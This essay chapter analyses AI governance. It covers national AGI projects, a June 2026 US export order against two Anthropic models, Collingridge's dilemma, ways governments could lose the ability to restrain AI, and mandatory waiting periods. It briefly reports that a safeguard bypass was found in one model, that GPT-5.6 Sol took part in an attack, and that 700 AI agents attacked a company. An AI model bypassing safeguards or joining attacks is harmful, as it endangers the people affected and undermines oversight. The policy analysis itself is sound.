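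Security is one argument for a single project. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report that found that, without government help, it may be impossible to keep foreign states from stealing model weights. One heavily guarded site is also easier to protect than five ordinary ones. But a thief who got into the only site would get everything, and a government could help guard private data centres without owning them.

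A single project would also end racing between companies in the same country, but it could make racing between countries worse. Barnett and Scher rate the risks of a US national project against those of a light government role:

| | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light government role | High | High | Medium | Medium |

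These ratings are judgements, and Barnett and Scher prefer an international halt to either option. But their reasoning about war is plausible, because a rival may see a national project as an attempt to dominate it. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a country that is behind its rival. If the rivalry is moderate or the country is not very capable, it waits until it has caught up before using a risky technology. A project that made the rivalry bitter could lead the country to use the technology while still behind.

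Having fewer independent developers can lower the chance that someone releases a dangerous model, but it can also lower the chance that someone discovers an important safety method. Suppose a model is too dangerous to release and each of five developers has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, compared with 10% for a single project. But if each developer also has a 30% chance of discovering the safety method, the chance that at least one discovers it is about 83% with five developers and 30% with one.

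A single project could recover some of this loss by running several teams, and Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a separate team for each approach to safety. The teams would still have the same leaders, who might rush all of them or reject the same good idea whenever a team proposed it. They would also have the same owner, and concentrating so much power creates a risk of abuse.

### The information problem inside the state

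Ownership removes the legal barriers to information. Officials who run a project don't have to prove that a law covers it, and its staff cannot refuse to answer by claiming a trade secret. But the officials still have to understand the work, and the engineers will understand it better than they do.

The Strategic Computing Initiative already showed that a funder with authority over a researcher may still be unable to get a detailed plan from him. Robert Kahn, who conceived the initiative, worked for DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, who needed such a plan to persuade Congress to fund it. According to Roland and Shiman, Kahn "would not, or could not" provide one, because he thought research was unpredictable and wanted to go where it led. He may not have been withholding anything. If the plan was impossible to write, Cooper could not get it by ordering Kahn to write it.

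Roland and Shiman ran into the problem themselves. DARPA commissioned their history and promised them full access to its records, but never provided it. They found more and better documents in former employees' garages, attics and basements than DARPA gave them. They saw little sign of a cover-up, and say the staff could not understand why anyone would want the papers.

Engineers in a public project may also be tempted to hide bad news, like the monopolist that misreports its costs, because reporting a serious fault could lose their team its funding or make it miss a deadline. Hastings-Woodhouse expects technical teams to learn of dangers first and wants rules that force them to tell their leaders. Teams would report at regular intervals, whenever a model showed an ability on a set list, and after each set increase in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as computing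 power. In 2025 OpenAI's safety framework called for new tests at every twofold increase, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. If effective compute grew 64-fold, leaders would receive six reports at OpenAI's interval, three at Anthropic's and two at Google DeepMind's.

For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a channel like CRITIC, which US agencies use to send urgent intelligence to the President. In its first year, CRITIC cut delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one. Such a channel would help only if someone recognised the danger and sent the message, so she also proposes internal auditors, a protected way for staff to disagree, and a board of technical experts with legal power to block new training runs.

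These are much the same tools that a regulator would use on a private company, so the government would have to build a regulator inside its own project. It would also lose some outside help, because a secret project would have no published promises to check and fewer outsiders able to notice a problem. Congress's auditors did expose DARPA's favouritism, but only weeks before the Strategic Computing Initiative ended.

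### What the Manhattan Project can teach

The Manhattan Project is the usual example of a government building a new technology quickly. It took about three years and cost about $2 billion at the time. The physicists knew what they were trying to make, and the July 1945 test clearly showed that they had succeeded. The government was the only customer and did not need the product to sell. The project also kept some of the benefits of competition by developing several ways of producing bomb material at once. This supports the view that a state can speed up a technology when it has a definite goal and will pay almost anything to reach it.

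AGI has no equivalent of that test. A model may pass every evaluation and still behave badly later, and people disagree about what would count as finishing. AI also has many customers. Private companies already know how to build the best models, so a government project would at first depend on their staff. Sandberg thinks the Manhattan Project is a poor guide even to speed, because it was part of an arms race and used a noticeable share of a superpower's budget.

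The analogy also weakens the arguments about security and information. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the project's main laboratory, passed its secrets to the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union still had to obtain uranium and build reactors, whereas someone who steals a model's weights needs only suitable computers. Secrecy also kept Harry Truman, then vice-president, from knowing what the project was building until he became president in April 1945 and had to decide whether to use the weapon.

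Hastings-Woodhouse wants the leaders of an AGI project to remain willing to abandon the race if they cannot make the technology safe. The Manhattan Project began largely from fear of a German bomb, but it continued after that fear had gone. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left in late 1944, when he learned that Germany had given up its bomb programme, and almost all his colleagues stayed. Giving a board the legal power to refuse the next training run would be a better safeguard than waiting for scientists to resign, provided its members did not also depend on the project's success.

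## A case of steering: the US order against two Anthropic models in June 2026

A government can also change what a company does without funding or owning it. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and by about ten that evening nobody could use either. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) calls the order the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model. Officials withdrew it less than three weeks later.

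### From a voluntary scheme to an order

On 2 June, ten days before the order against Anthropic's models, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It gave agencies 60 days to design a process, meant to be voluntary, through which developers could show the government their most capable models before release. Under the text published in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), nothing in that part of the executive order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This clause did not protect Anthropic, because it covers only the new scheme and the executive order leaves agencies' existing legal powers unchanged.

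Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, which was sold to the public, had strong protections against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners that defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent.

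The next day, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to a company source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), they gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat they did not describe. Anthropic left the models running. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and shut them down that night.

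Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to negotiate. CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) told them their first changes were not good enough, according to a US official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He kept the right to change the list "at any time", Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports. On 30 June he lifted the remaining controls, and on 1 July Fable 5 became available to the public again worldwide. The German broadcaster DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them proactively.

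### Why an order about foreigners affected everyone

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) says the department has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. The department does not publish the letters, though broader public rules often follow.

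The letter to Anthropic required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use the models. Under the "deemed export" rule, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States is treated as exporting it to that person's country. The requirement therefore covered a Canadian working in California, and even Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately and faced criminal and civil penalties for mistakes, so the only sure way to comply was to switch the models off for everyone.

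Lutnick apparently wanted this result. Axios reports that when Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called him that night and realised the models would have to go offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

### What officials knew, and from whom

Much of the government's information came from companies. Anthropic had told officials several times that it planned to release Fable 5 on 9 June. Anthropic says officials tested the safeguards beforehand and explicitly approved the release, though in Axios' first report a source close to the company said only that the government did not object. The warning about the safeguards came from Amazon and, according to Axios, at least five other companies. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models.

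Officials also worried about who was using Mythos. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, say the government had approved 111 organisations for access to an earlier version, and that Anthropic later added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. Anthropic cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked, but the NSA was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

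This helps explain why Lutnick's letter gave a different reason from the one in most news reports. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), he wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models. But Fable 5's safeguards and access to Mythos 5 were separate problems, and solving one would not solve the other.

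The government says it did not simply take Amazon's word. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, as S&P Global (2026) reported in July. When a member asked whether his own bureau had done the analysis, he said this was CAISI's job. He also said there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but they don't have to approve an "is informed" letter.

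Anthropic disputes how serious the problem was. It says several weaker models found the same software flaws, and all eight other models it tested could match Fable 5's one demonstration of exploiting a flaw. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the bypass made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it. A source close to Anthropic denies that the company refused.

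Finding a weakness in a safeguard is poor evidence of danger if nearly every model has one. Suppose officials thought there was a 20% chance that Fable 5's safeguards were dangerously weak. If testers can find a bypass like Amazon's in every model with weak safeguards and in 95% of models with adequate ones, finding one raises that chance only to

0.20 / (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.95) ≈ 21%.

These figures are only an illustration, but officials needed to know how much more the bypass would help an attacker than other models would. On 12 June the government had no scale that scored a bypass by how much extra help it gives, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to discover and use. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google after the order.

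CAISI's later opinion does not settle the dispute either. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the case for a worldwide shutdown looks weak, but this is Anthropic's account of CAISI's opinion. Even safeguards that are extraordinarily strong by the industry's standards may not be good enough for a model that finds and exploits software flaws better than almost any human expert.

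### Doubts about the legal power

According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick relied on two powers. The first comes from a 2018 law that lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The second comes from a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. That regulation hardly explains why the rule also covered civilians in countries such as Norway.

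It's also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. A customer sends a question and receives an answer, but not the model's weights. Mayer Brown points to three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department said remote access to software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power.

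The government has a case. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) argues that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that a frontier model is the kind of product they exist to govern. Officials could add that a rival can train its own model on another model's answers, so access gives away some of the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* replies that the deemed export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can, with much work, recover the source code from it.

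In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) calls the legal framework plausible on its face, but a researcher at LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". The doubts seem stronger than the defence, at least for such a broad order. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June but dropped the case after access returned, according to its law firm, Spencer Fane (*Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). That challenge therefore ended without a ruling, and the department can issue such an order again.

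### Speed, breadth and secrecy

The best defence of the order is that it was fast. Lutnick acted the day after Jassy's warning, without waiting for the public consultation that a new regulation would have needed. He also reversed his decision quickly once Anthropic had made changes. Anthropic trained an additional filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, although it also blocks more of programmers' harmless requests. Christakis (2026), in *The Anthropic episode*, accepts that officials may have had a legitimate cybersecurity concern, but also that their response may have been misguided or disproportionate.

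Most critics object to the way the government acted, and many accept that it should be able to block a dangerous model. Amodei himself had called for such a power days earlier, with protection against political favouritism. Anthropic complains in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. This made it harder for Anthropic to correct any problem and for others to judge whether one existed. In Axios's *They screwed us* (2026), administration officials said that Anthropic had not taken the matter seriously, and a White House official said that "our hands were tied".

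The breadth of the order also harmed US allies. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says that Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost it within days. People who defend hospitals and banks there lost a tool for finding flaws before criminals did. Chatham House also criticises the reversals for confusing markets and investors. That objection is less persuasive on its own, because a government should correct its mistakes. The problem was that nobody outside the talks could tell what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted.

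Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, proposes graduated responses. A narrow bypass might require only a patch and some monitoring, and a more serious one might require restricting who could use the model. In an emergency, a new agency would have 72 hours to check the claim before it could impose a temporary order, and would have to justify the order in writing within 30 days. On that timetable, Anthropic would have had until the evening of Sunday 14 June to make its case. The delay would be dangerous if criminals were already using the bypass, so the agency might need a way to restrict a model during those three days.

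The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, which software lacks. This is a good objection to controlling models that people can download, but Fable 5 had a chokepoint because Anthropic could switch it off.

### From one letter to de facto licensing

On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. CEO Sam Altman said he had planned a public launch but limited it at the government's request. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July. No law had required OpenAI to wait, but it had just seen the government's order against Anthropic. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to licensing, because the government now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets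 early access and when the public can use it.

Kessler gave that argument some support. When a congressman asked how the government could get the next company to come forward voluntarily, Kessler said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) points out that Anthropic had already given the government a preview of its model and worked with the government to reduce risks, so cooperating had not been enough to avoid an order.

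The White House said it had finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline. But Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained or who had seen it. Officials discussed it with large technology companies at a closed meeting on 4 August. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, report that open models would be exempt. These models are the hardest to control after release.

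In September a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that keeping the framework secret favours the big companies that have read it. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the framework was still unpublished on 13 October and that even the range of models it covered was unclear.

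"De facto licensing" fairly describes what companies face, but an ordinary licensing system would protect them better. Licence applicants can usually read the standard, expect a decision by a certain date and appeal against a refusal, while a developer with a new frontier model has none of these assurances. The term may also suggest wider coverage than exists. Discussing the executive order, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a voluntary scheme will have gaps if major developers stay out or if officials define the models too narrowly.

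### Which links held

Detection was the easiest step in this case, because Anthropic had announced the models and told the government when they were coming. Action was the other step that worked well, since officials found a power they could use the same day and the company, which had hundreds of millions of users, obeyed within five hours.

The government's understanding was much weaker. It had helped to test Fable 5 for weeks, then changed its mind within a day of a phone call from another company. New evidence can justify such a change, but on 12 June officials could not or would not explain to Anthropic what the evidence showed. CAISI's small staff could hardly have checked thoroughly overnight.

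The response was also poorly chosen. If Anthropic's tests are right, anyone who lost access to Fable 5 could have got the same help with those flaws from another model, so the shutdown did little to protect against the bypass that prompted it. The shutdown made more sense as a way to keep Mythos 5 from foreign intelligence services, but officials could have done that by restricting Mythos 5 alone.

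Nobody has measured the danger, so we can't tell whether officials acted in time. No disaster is known to have happened in June, but that would be expected whether the order prevented an attack or there was never going to be one. The new filter does at least show that the government can steer a developer towards stronger safeguards. But officials had not published a standard for Anthropic to meet, which makes it hard to say how far they had chosen that direction in advance.

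A government that controls releases can still miss what a model does inside the company. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol the day after the government approved it, during the Hugging Face attack, in which the model took part.

This one case is also weak evidence that the US could steer developers or models that are harder to control. Anthropic is American, ran its models as an online service and wanted good relations with Washington, even though it was in a dispute with the Pentagon and some critics suspected the order was retaliation. A Chinese developer could have ignored Lutnick's letter, and even a developer that complied could not have recalled an open-weight model that others had already downloaded.

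## Acting before the means of control are lost

The order against Fable 5 worked because it came while Anthropic still ran every copy of the model. David Collingridge, a British academic, described the general problem of timing in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

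### Collingridge's dilemma and his answer

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that a young technology is still changing, and that its effects appear only as people build it into products, spread it widely and come to depend on it. Studying the early version more carefully therefore helps only a little. For example, no study of a 2022 chatbot could have shown how 700 AI agents would behave when they attacked another company in 2026.

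Control becomes difficult mainly because of what Collingridge called entrenchment. Once a hospital has arranged its records, staffing and budget around a piece of software, it can't replace the software without changing those too. According to Genus and Stirling, he also pointed out that competitors tend to improve the same design instead of looking for alternatives, and that technologies that need long lead times, heavy investment and specialised infrastructure, such as nuclear power, are slow and expensive to correct.

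Energy planners could entrench a technology even by being cautious. They built extra power stations in case demand grew, consumers got used to the plentiful supply, and their demand rose. AI companies could start a similar cycle by building data centres for customers they don't yet have, because they then have a strong incentive to find those customers.

Collingridge wanted people to make decisions that they could correct quickly and cheaply, as he did not expect better forecasts to solve the dilemma. If nobody knows what a correction would cost, he advised choosing the option with low fixed costs, since a mistake then wastes less. He also preferred many small units to a few large ones, though he recognised that this gives up economies of scale. He wanted people to keep watching a technology even after it was entrenched.

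By this standard, a model that its developer runs online is a much better choice than an open-weight model. The standard also applies to laws. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gives the example of SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. By January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading reasoning model on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. If the bill had become law, legislators would have needed to pass another bill to change the threshold, whereas an agency with power over the definition could have changed it much sooner.

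Collingridge's advice works best when a single decision-maker controls the choice. Several companies and countries are developing frontier AI, and if one of them does something irreversible, the others' caution may not matter.

### Fifteen ways to lose the option

Barnett applies this concern to AI by asking whether governments will still be able to restrain its development if they decide they must. By his definition, governments keep this option if they could still impose sufficient restrictions after coming to believe that further frontier development posed unacceptable risks. The definition doesn't require anyone to think restrictions are justified today.

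The severe restrictions he has in mind come from an international agreement that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose, centred on the United States and China. Governments would ban training runs above a compute threshold, move all but the smallest groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, restrict research that would make the threshold useless, and inspect one another. People could keep using existing models.

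Barnett finds 15 ways in which governments could lose this option and rates how reversible each one is.

| | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Developers defeat chip monitoring | Governments lose track of existing chips, or of new chip production | |
| Training thresholds | | Distributed training; failed limits on research | Better algorithms; new methods, including longer computing at the time of use |
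| Dangerous models | | | Someone develops one, releases one, or releases one that can run autonomously |
| Politics | Company influence; states that refuse inspection; weak enforcement | Dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical change | |

The hardware and threshold rows mostly concern chips that escape tracking and compute limits that become less effective over time. The row on dangerous models is the bleakest, partly because Barnett defines them broadly, including any model that could do enough AI research to produce a catastrophically dangerous successor. Creating one may lose the option, because nobody knows how to prove to a rival state that every copy is gone. Ordinary training spreads copies across many chips and saves many more along the way. Governments would then have to control who runs the model, which is much harder than controlling training.

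Political obstacles look easier to remove. Barnett notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust. But leaders may agree to act only after they have lost the means to do so. A reversible failure can also cause an irreversible one. On Barnett's account, eight of the other 14 pathways, including a state's refusal to allow inspections, could lead directly to the development of a dangerous model.

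These ratings are one researcher's judgements, and he attaches no probabilities to them. He also sets a very high standard for success, a worldwide ban that rivals can verify. A government that lost that option might still be able to make American companies test their models. The label "almost impossible to reverse" is also a poor guide to urgency, which depends on the amount of progress as well as its permanence. Researchers can't unlearn a better algorithm, but they have been improving algorithms for years without making control hopeless.

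### A threshold that nobody can see

Governments might not notice when they lose the means to control AI development. According to Barnett, nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, how to predict a model's abilities before training it, or how to tell whether a model could drive dangerous AI research by itself. He concludes that governments should act early, because a clear signal may come too late.

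Recent evidence supports his view that measurement is difficult. In October 2026 the evaluator METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). METR had unusually good access, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it could have helped other developers. A government that relied on the published version would therefore have less evidence than the researchers, who were themselves uncertain.

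But governments would still have some evidence to act on. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results suggest that AI still lacks some of the judgement that research requires, and officials could treat a sudden improvement on such tasks as a warning. Some of Barnett's events are also public, such as a company publishing a model's weights, although people may learn only later how dangerous the model is.

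The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) takes a harder line in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, comparing AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only sensible response is to stop the car. The comparison is fair about the uncertainty, but it assumes that a developer would lose almost nothing by stopping and that there are no other developers.

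Governments have a reason to act quickly even if they cannot tell when the point of no return will come. Suppose it will come within the next 60 months and is equally likely to fall in any of them. A government that needs 24 months to act has a 40% chance of being too late, while one that needs 12 months has a 20% chance. Each month that a government saves reduces the risk by about 1.7 percentage points.

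### A 90-day review and a two-year law

METR measures AI progress by the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model can complete half the time. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's mostly software tasks. Over *t* months, it therefore grows by a factor of

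2^(*t* / 3.6).

During a 90-day review, the length of the tasks that the best models can do grows by a factor of about 1.8. If an agency began reviewing a model that could do ten-hour tasks, the best models might be doing 18-hour tasks when it finished.

Laws take much longer. A California state senator introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and it took effect a year later, long enough for tenfold growth at the current rate. That was quick, and it followed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which was introduced in February 2024 and failed. New York's RAISE Act, introduced in March 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, will have taken 22 months, long enough for about 70-fold growth.

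The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force 39 months later. AI was progressing more slowly for much of that period than it is now, so applying today's rate would overstate AI's growth over those 39 months. The delay still mattered, because ChatGPT appeared before lawmakers had finished, and the Commission could not enforce the rules they added for general-purpose models until August 2026, more than five years after its proposal.

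The doubling time seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that it changed by less than 10% in every variation. Within that range, the length of tasks that models can complete would grow by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9 in 90 days. The task lengths themselves are less certain, since one kind of error could make them wrong by a factor of 2.3, and a model that can do tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as dangerous. Still, the figures show that a test result can be out of date before a legislature holds its first vote.

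Most of a government's delay comes from acquiring powers, hiring staff and arranging access to information, and it can do much of this before an emergency. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. But Lutnick acted within a day of Amazon's warning because he was using powers he believed he already had.

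### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock call their version of this idea "radical optionality". Governments would build up their information, staff and legal authority now, but hold back from strict regulation until they had evidence that it was necessary. The argument has four premises:

- AI could transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, and could do so within ten years.
- Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do or how best to govern it.
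- It will have military uses, so governments will end up overseeing it in some way.
- Building the institutions to do this well takes years.

Most of Winter and Bullock's proposals concern information and people. They want companies to report to a federal agency, outside auditors to check the reports, and wider protection for whistleblowers. They would also give CAISI more money and a permanent legal basis, and create a reserve of private experts for emergencies. Some rules could take effect only after a specified event, such as a model passing a test for dangerous capabilities. Winter and Bullock think all this would hardly burden the industry. A reporting rule proposed by the Biden administration would have required about five companies to each send the Commerce Department one email every few months.

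Preparation of this kind is like insurance. Let *C* be its full cost, including any harm from misuse of the new powers. Let *p* be the chance that governments will need to restrain AI, *q* the chance that they would otherwise have lost the option by then, and *L* the loss that restraint would avoid. If preparation reliably preserves the option, it is worthwhile when

*C* < *p* × *q* × *L*.

With *p* = 0.1, *q* = 0.5 and *L* = 1,000, the limit is

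0.1 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 50.

If the units are billions of dollars, a government should be willing to pay up to $50 billion to prepare, even though there is a 95% chance that the preparation will prove unnecessary. If preparation would save the option only half the time, the limit falls to $25 billion.

### Unused powers and guessed numbers

An obvious objection is that officials tend to use the powers they have. Suppose the preparation costs 5 to build, and there is a 10% chance that some later government abuses it and does 300 of harm. The full cost is then

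5 + 0.1 × 300 = 35,

which is within the limit of 50. If the chance of abuse is 20%, the full cost is 65 and the preparation is no longer worthwhile. A government could therefore spend very little money on a power and still make a bad bargain.

Winter and Bullock take the risk of abuse seriously, citing the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as an apparent abuse of powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies. They therefore don't recommend expanding emergency laws such as the Defense Production Act, and they want elected politicians to supervise the agencies. This is a good answer for reports and evaluators, since neither can shut down a company. It is less reassuring for stronger powers, because in the United States the supervisors would include the White House, which may be the source of the abuse.

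However good its information, a government without a suitable emergency power to stop a model would have to improvise, as Lutnick did in June with export controls. His order is evidence that officials do eventually use dormant powers, and that they may use a clumsy one if they lack a suitable one.

The other weakness is that every input to the formula is a guess. If reasonable estimates of *p* range from 0.01 to 0.3 and those of *q* from 0.2 to 0.8, then with *L* still at 1,000 the limit could be anything from 2 to 240, so the formula can't show whether a measure that costs 50 is worth taking. It is more useful for cheap measures. The Institute for Progress estimates that CAISI could do its full job for $84 million a year. Over 20 years that comes to about $1.7 billion, which is below even the lowest limit, although testing alone would not preserve the whole option.

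Winter and Bullock go further and say that governments should spend almost without limit, because even a 5% chance of some positive effect would justify the cost. That doesn't follow, because a small effect on an enormous problem can be worth less than the money spent to achieve it, and the formula always gives a finite limit on spending.

Barnett also wants governments to prepare, but his proposals are more intrusive. They include AI chips that work only if they securely report their location, and limits on direct chip sales to small buyers, who would rent computing power online instead. He considers the present burden fairly small. These measures would do more than reports to preserve the option he wants, but they would also help officials monitor legitimate users, so the chance of misuse deserves more weight.

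Politicians can also undo preparations. The Commerce Department abandoned its reporting rule after President Trump revoked the executive order it was based on. And while a government prepares, companies keep improving their algorithms and models. Reports and whistleblowers may warn officials about the five changes that Barnett considers almost impossible to reverse, but can't prevent them.

### Waiting periods

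Slowing development would give governments more time to prepare. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlined a law that would include a "speed limit" on AI that improves AI. Developers would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable new model to make future frontier models more capable. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. It also delayed the start of pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

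*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress. If every improvement to a model had to wait 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, full automation of AI research would arrive about two months later, and AI that could do nearly all office work about 3.5 to 5 months later. With 14-day waits, these delays would be about two and four weeks, respectively. Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

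The training delay has so little effect because research continues. Anthropic's staff can spend the six weeks improving their methods, so the training run starts later but with better methods. Research also continues during waiting periods. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, explain that researchers carry on with the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. They calculate that 14-day waits would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 37 days. If it took six more generations of models to get there, as Häggström supposes, stopping all work during each wait would delay it by 84 days.

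All these delays are highly uncertain. Gould and Bostock also used the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement with Lifland adds little independent support. The figures measure only how much later a capability arrives, not what people do with the time. During its delay, Anthropic moved staff to security and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times. The count doesn't measure how serious the issues were, but if even one would have let somebody steal a dangerous model, fixing it was probably worth more than a delay of three days.

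A government could also use the wait to study the model much more thoroughly. UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra for four days, and it would now have 90. That would still be too short to build another range like Zero Energy, which took five months. To enforce the wait, officials would need information from inside the company and would have to decide what counts as "significantly" more capable. Lifland generously assumes that every small improvement triggers a wait, so a developer that could call some improvements minor would lose less time than he estimates.

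The deepest disagreement is about how much time safety research needs. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing AI improvements so that work on the risks could keep up, and suggested that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Gould and Bostock's estimate for a 60-day wait is about four months. Lifland thinks the work will take many years and wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States seeks an agreement with China. In July, the AI Futures Project published a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

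How long the United States could delay without falling behind therefore depends partly on its lead over China. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A delay of 3.5 to 5 months would fit within that lead but use up much of it. A delay of several years would exceed it, so the United States would fall behind unless China slowed down too.

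## When the state's motives fail

The powers that let a government restrain AI also let it favour a company, silence its own experts or punish a critic. An official who wants the wrong thing may know all the facts, have a capable staff and act without delay.

### Regulation as a prize

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire their regulation, and that regulators run it mainly for the industry's benefit. A state can offer an industry subsidies, barriers to new competitors, restrictions on substitute products and fixed prices. He cited the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let a new major airline start since 1938.

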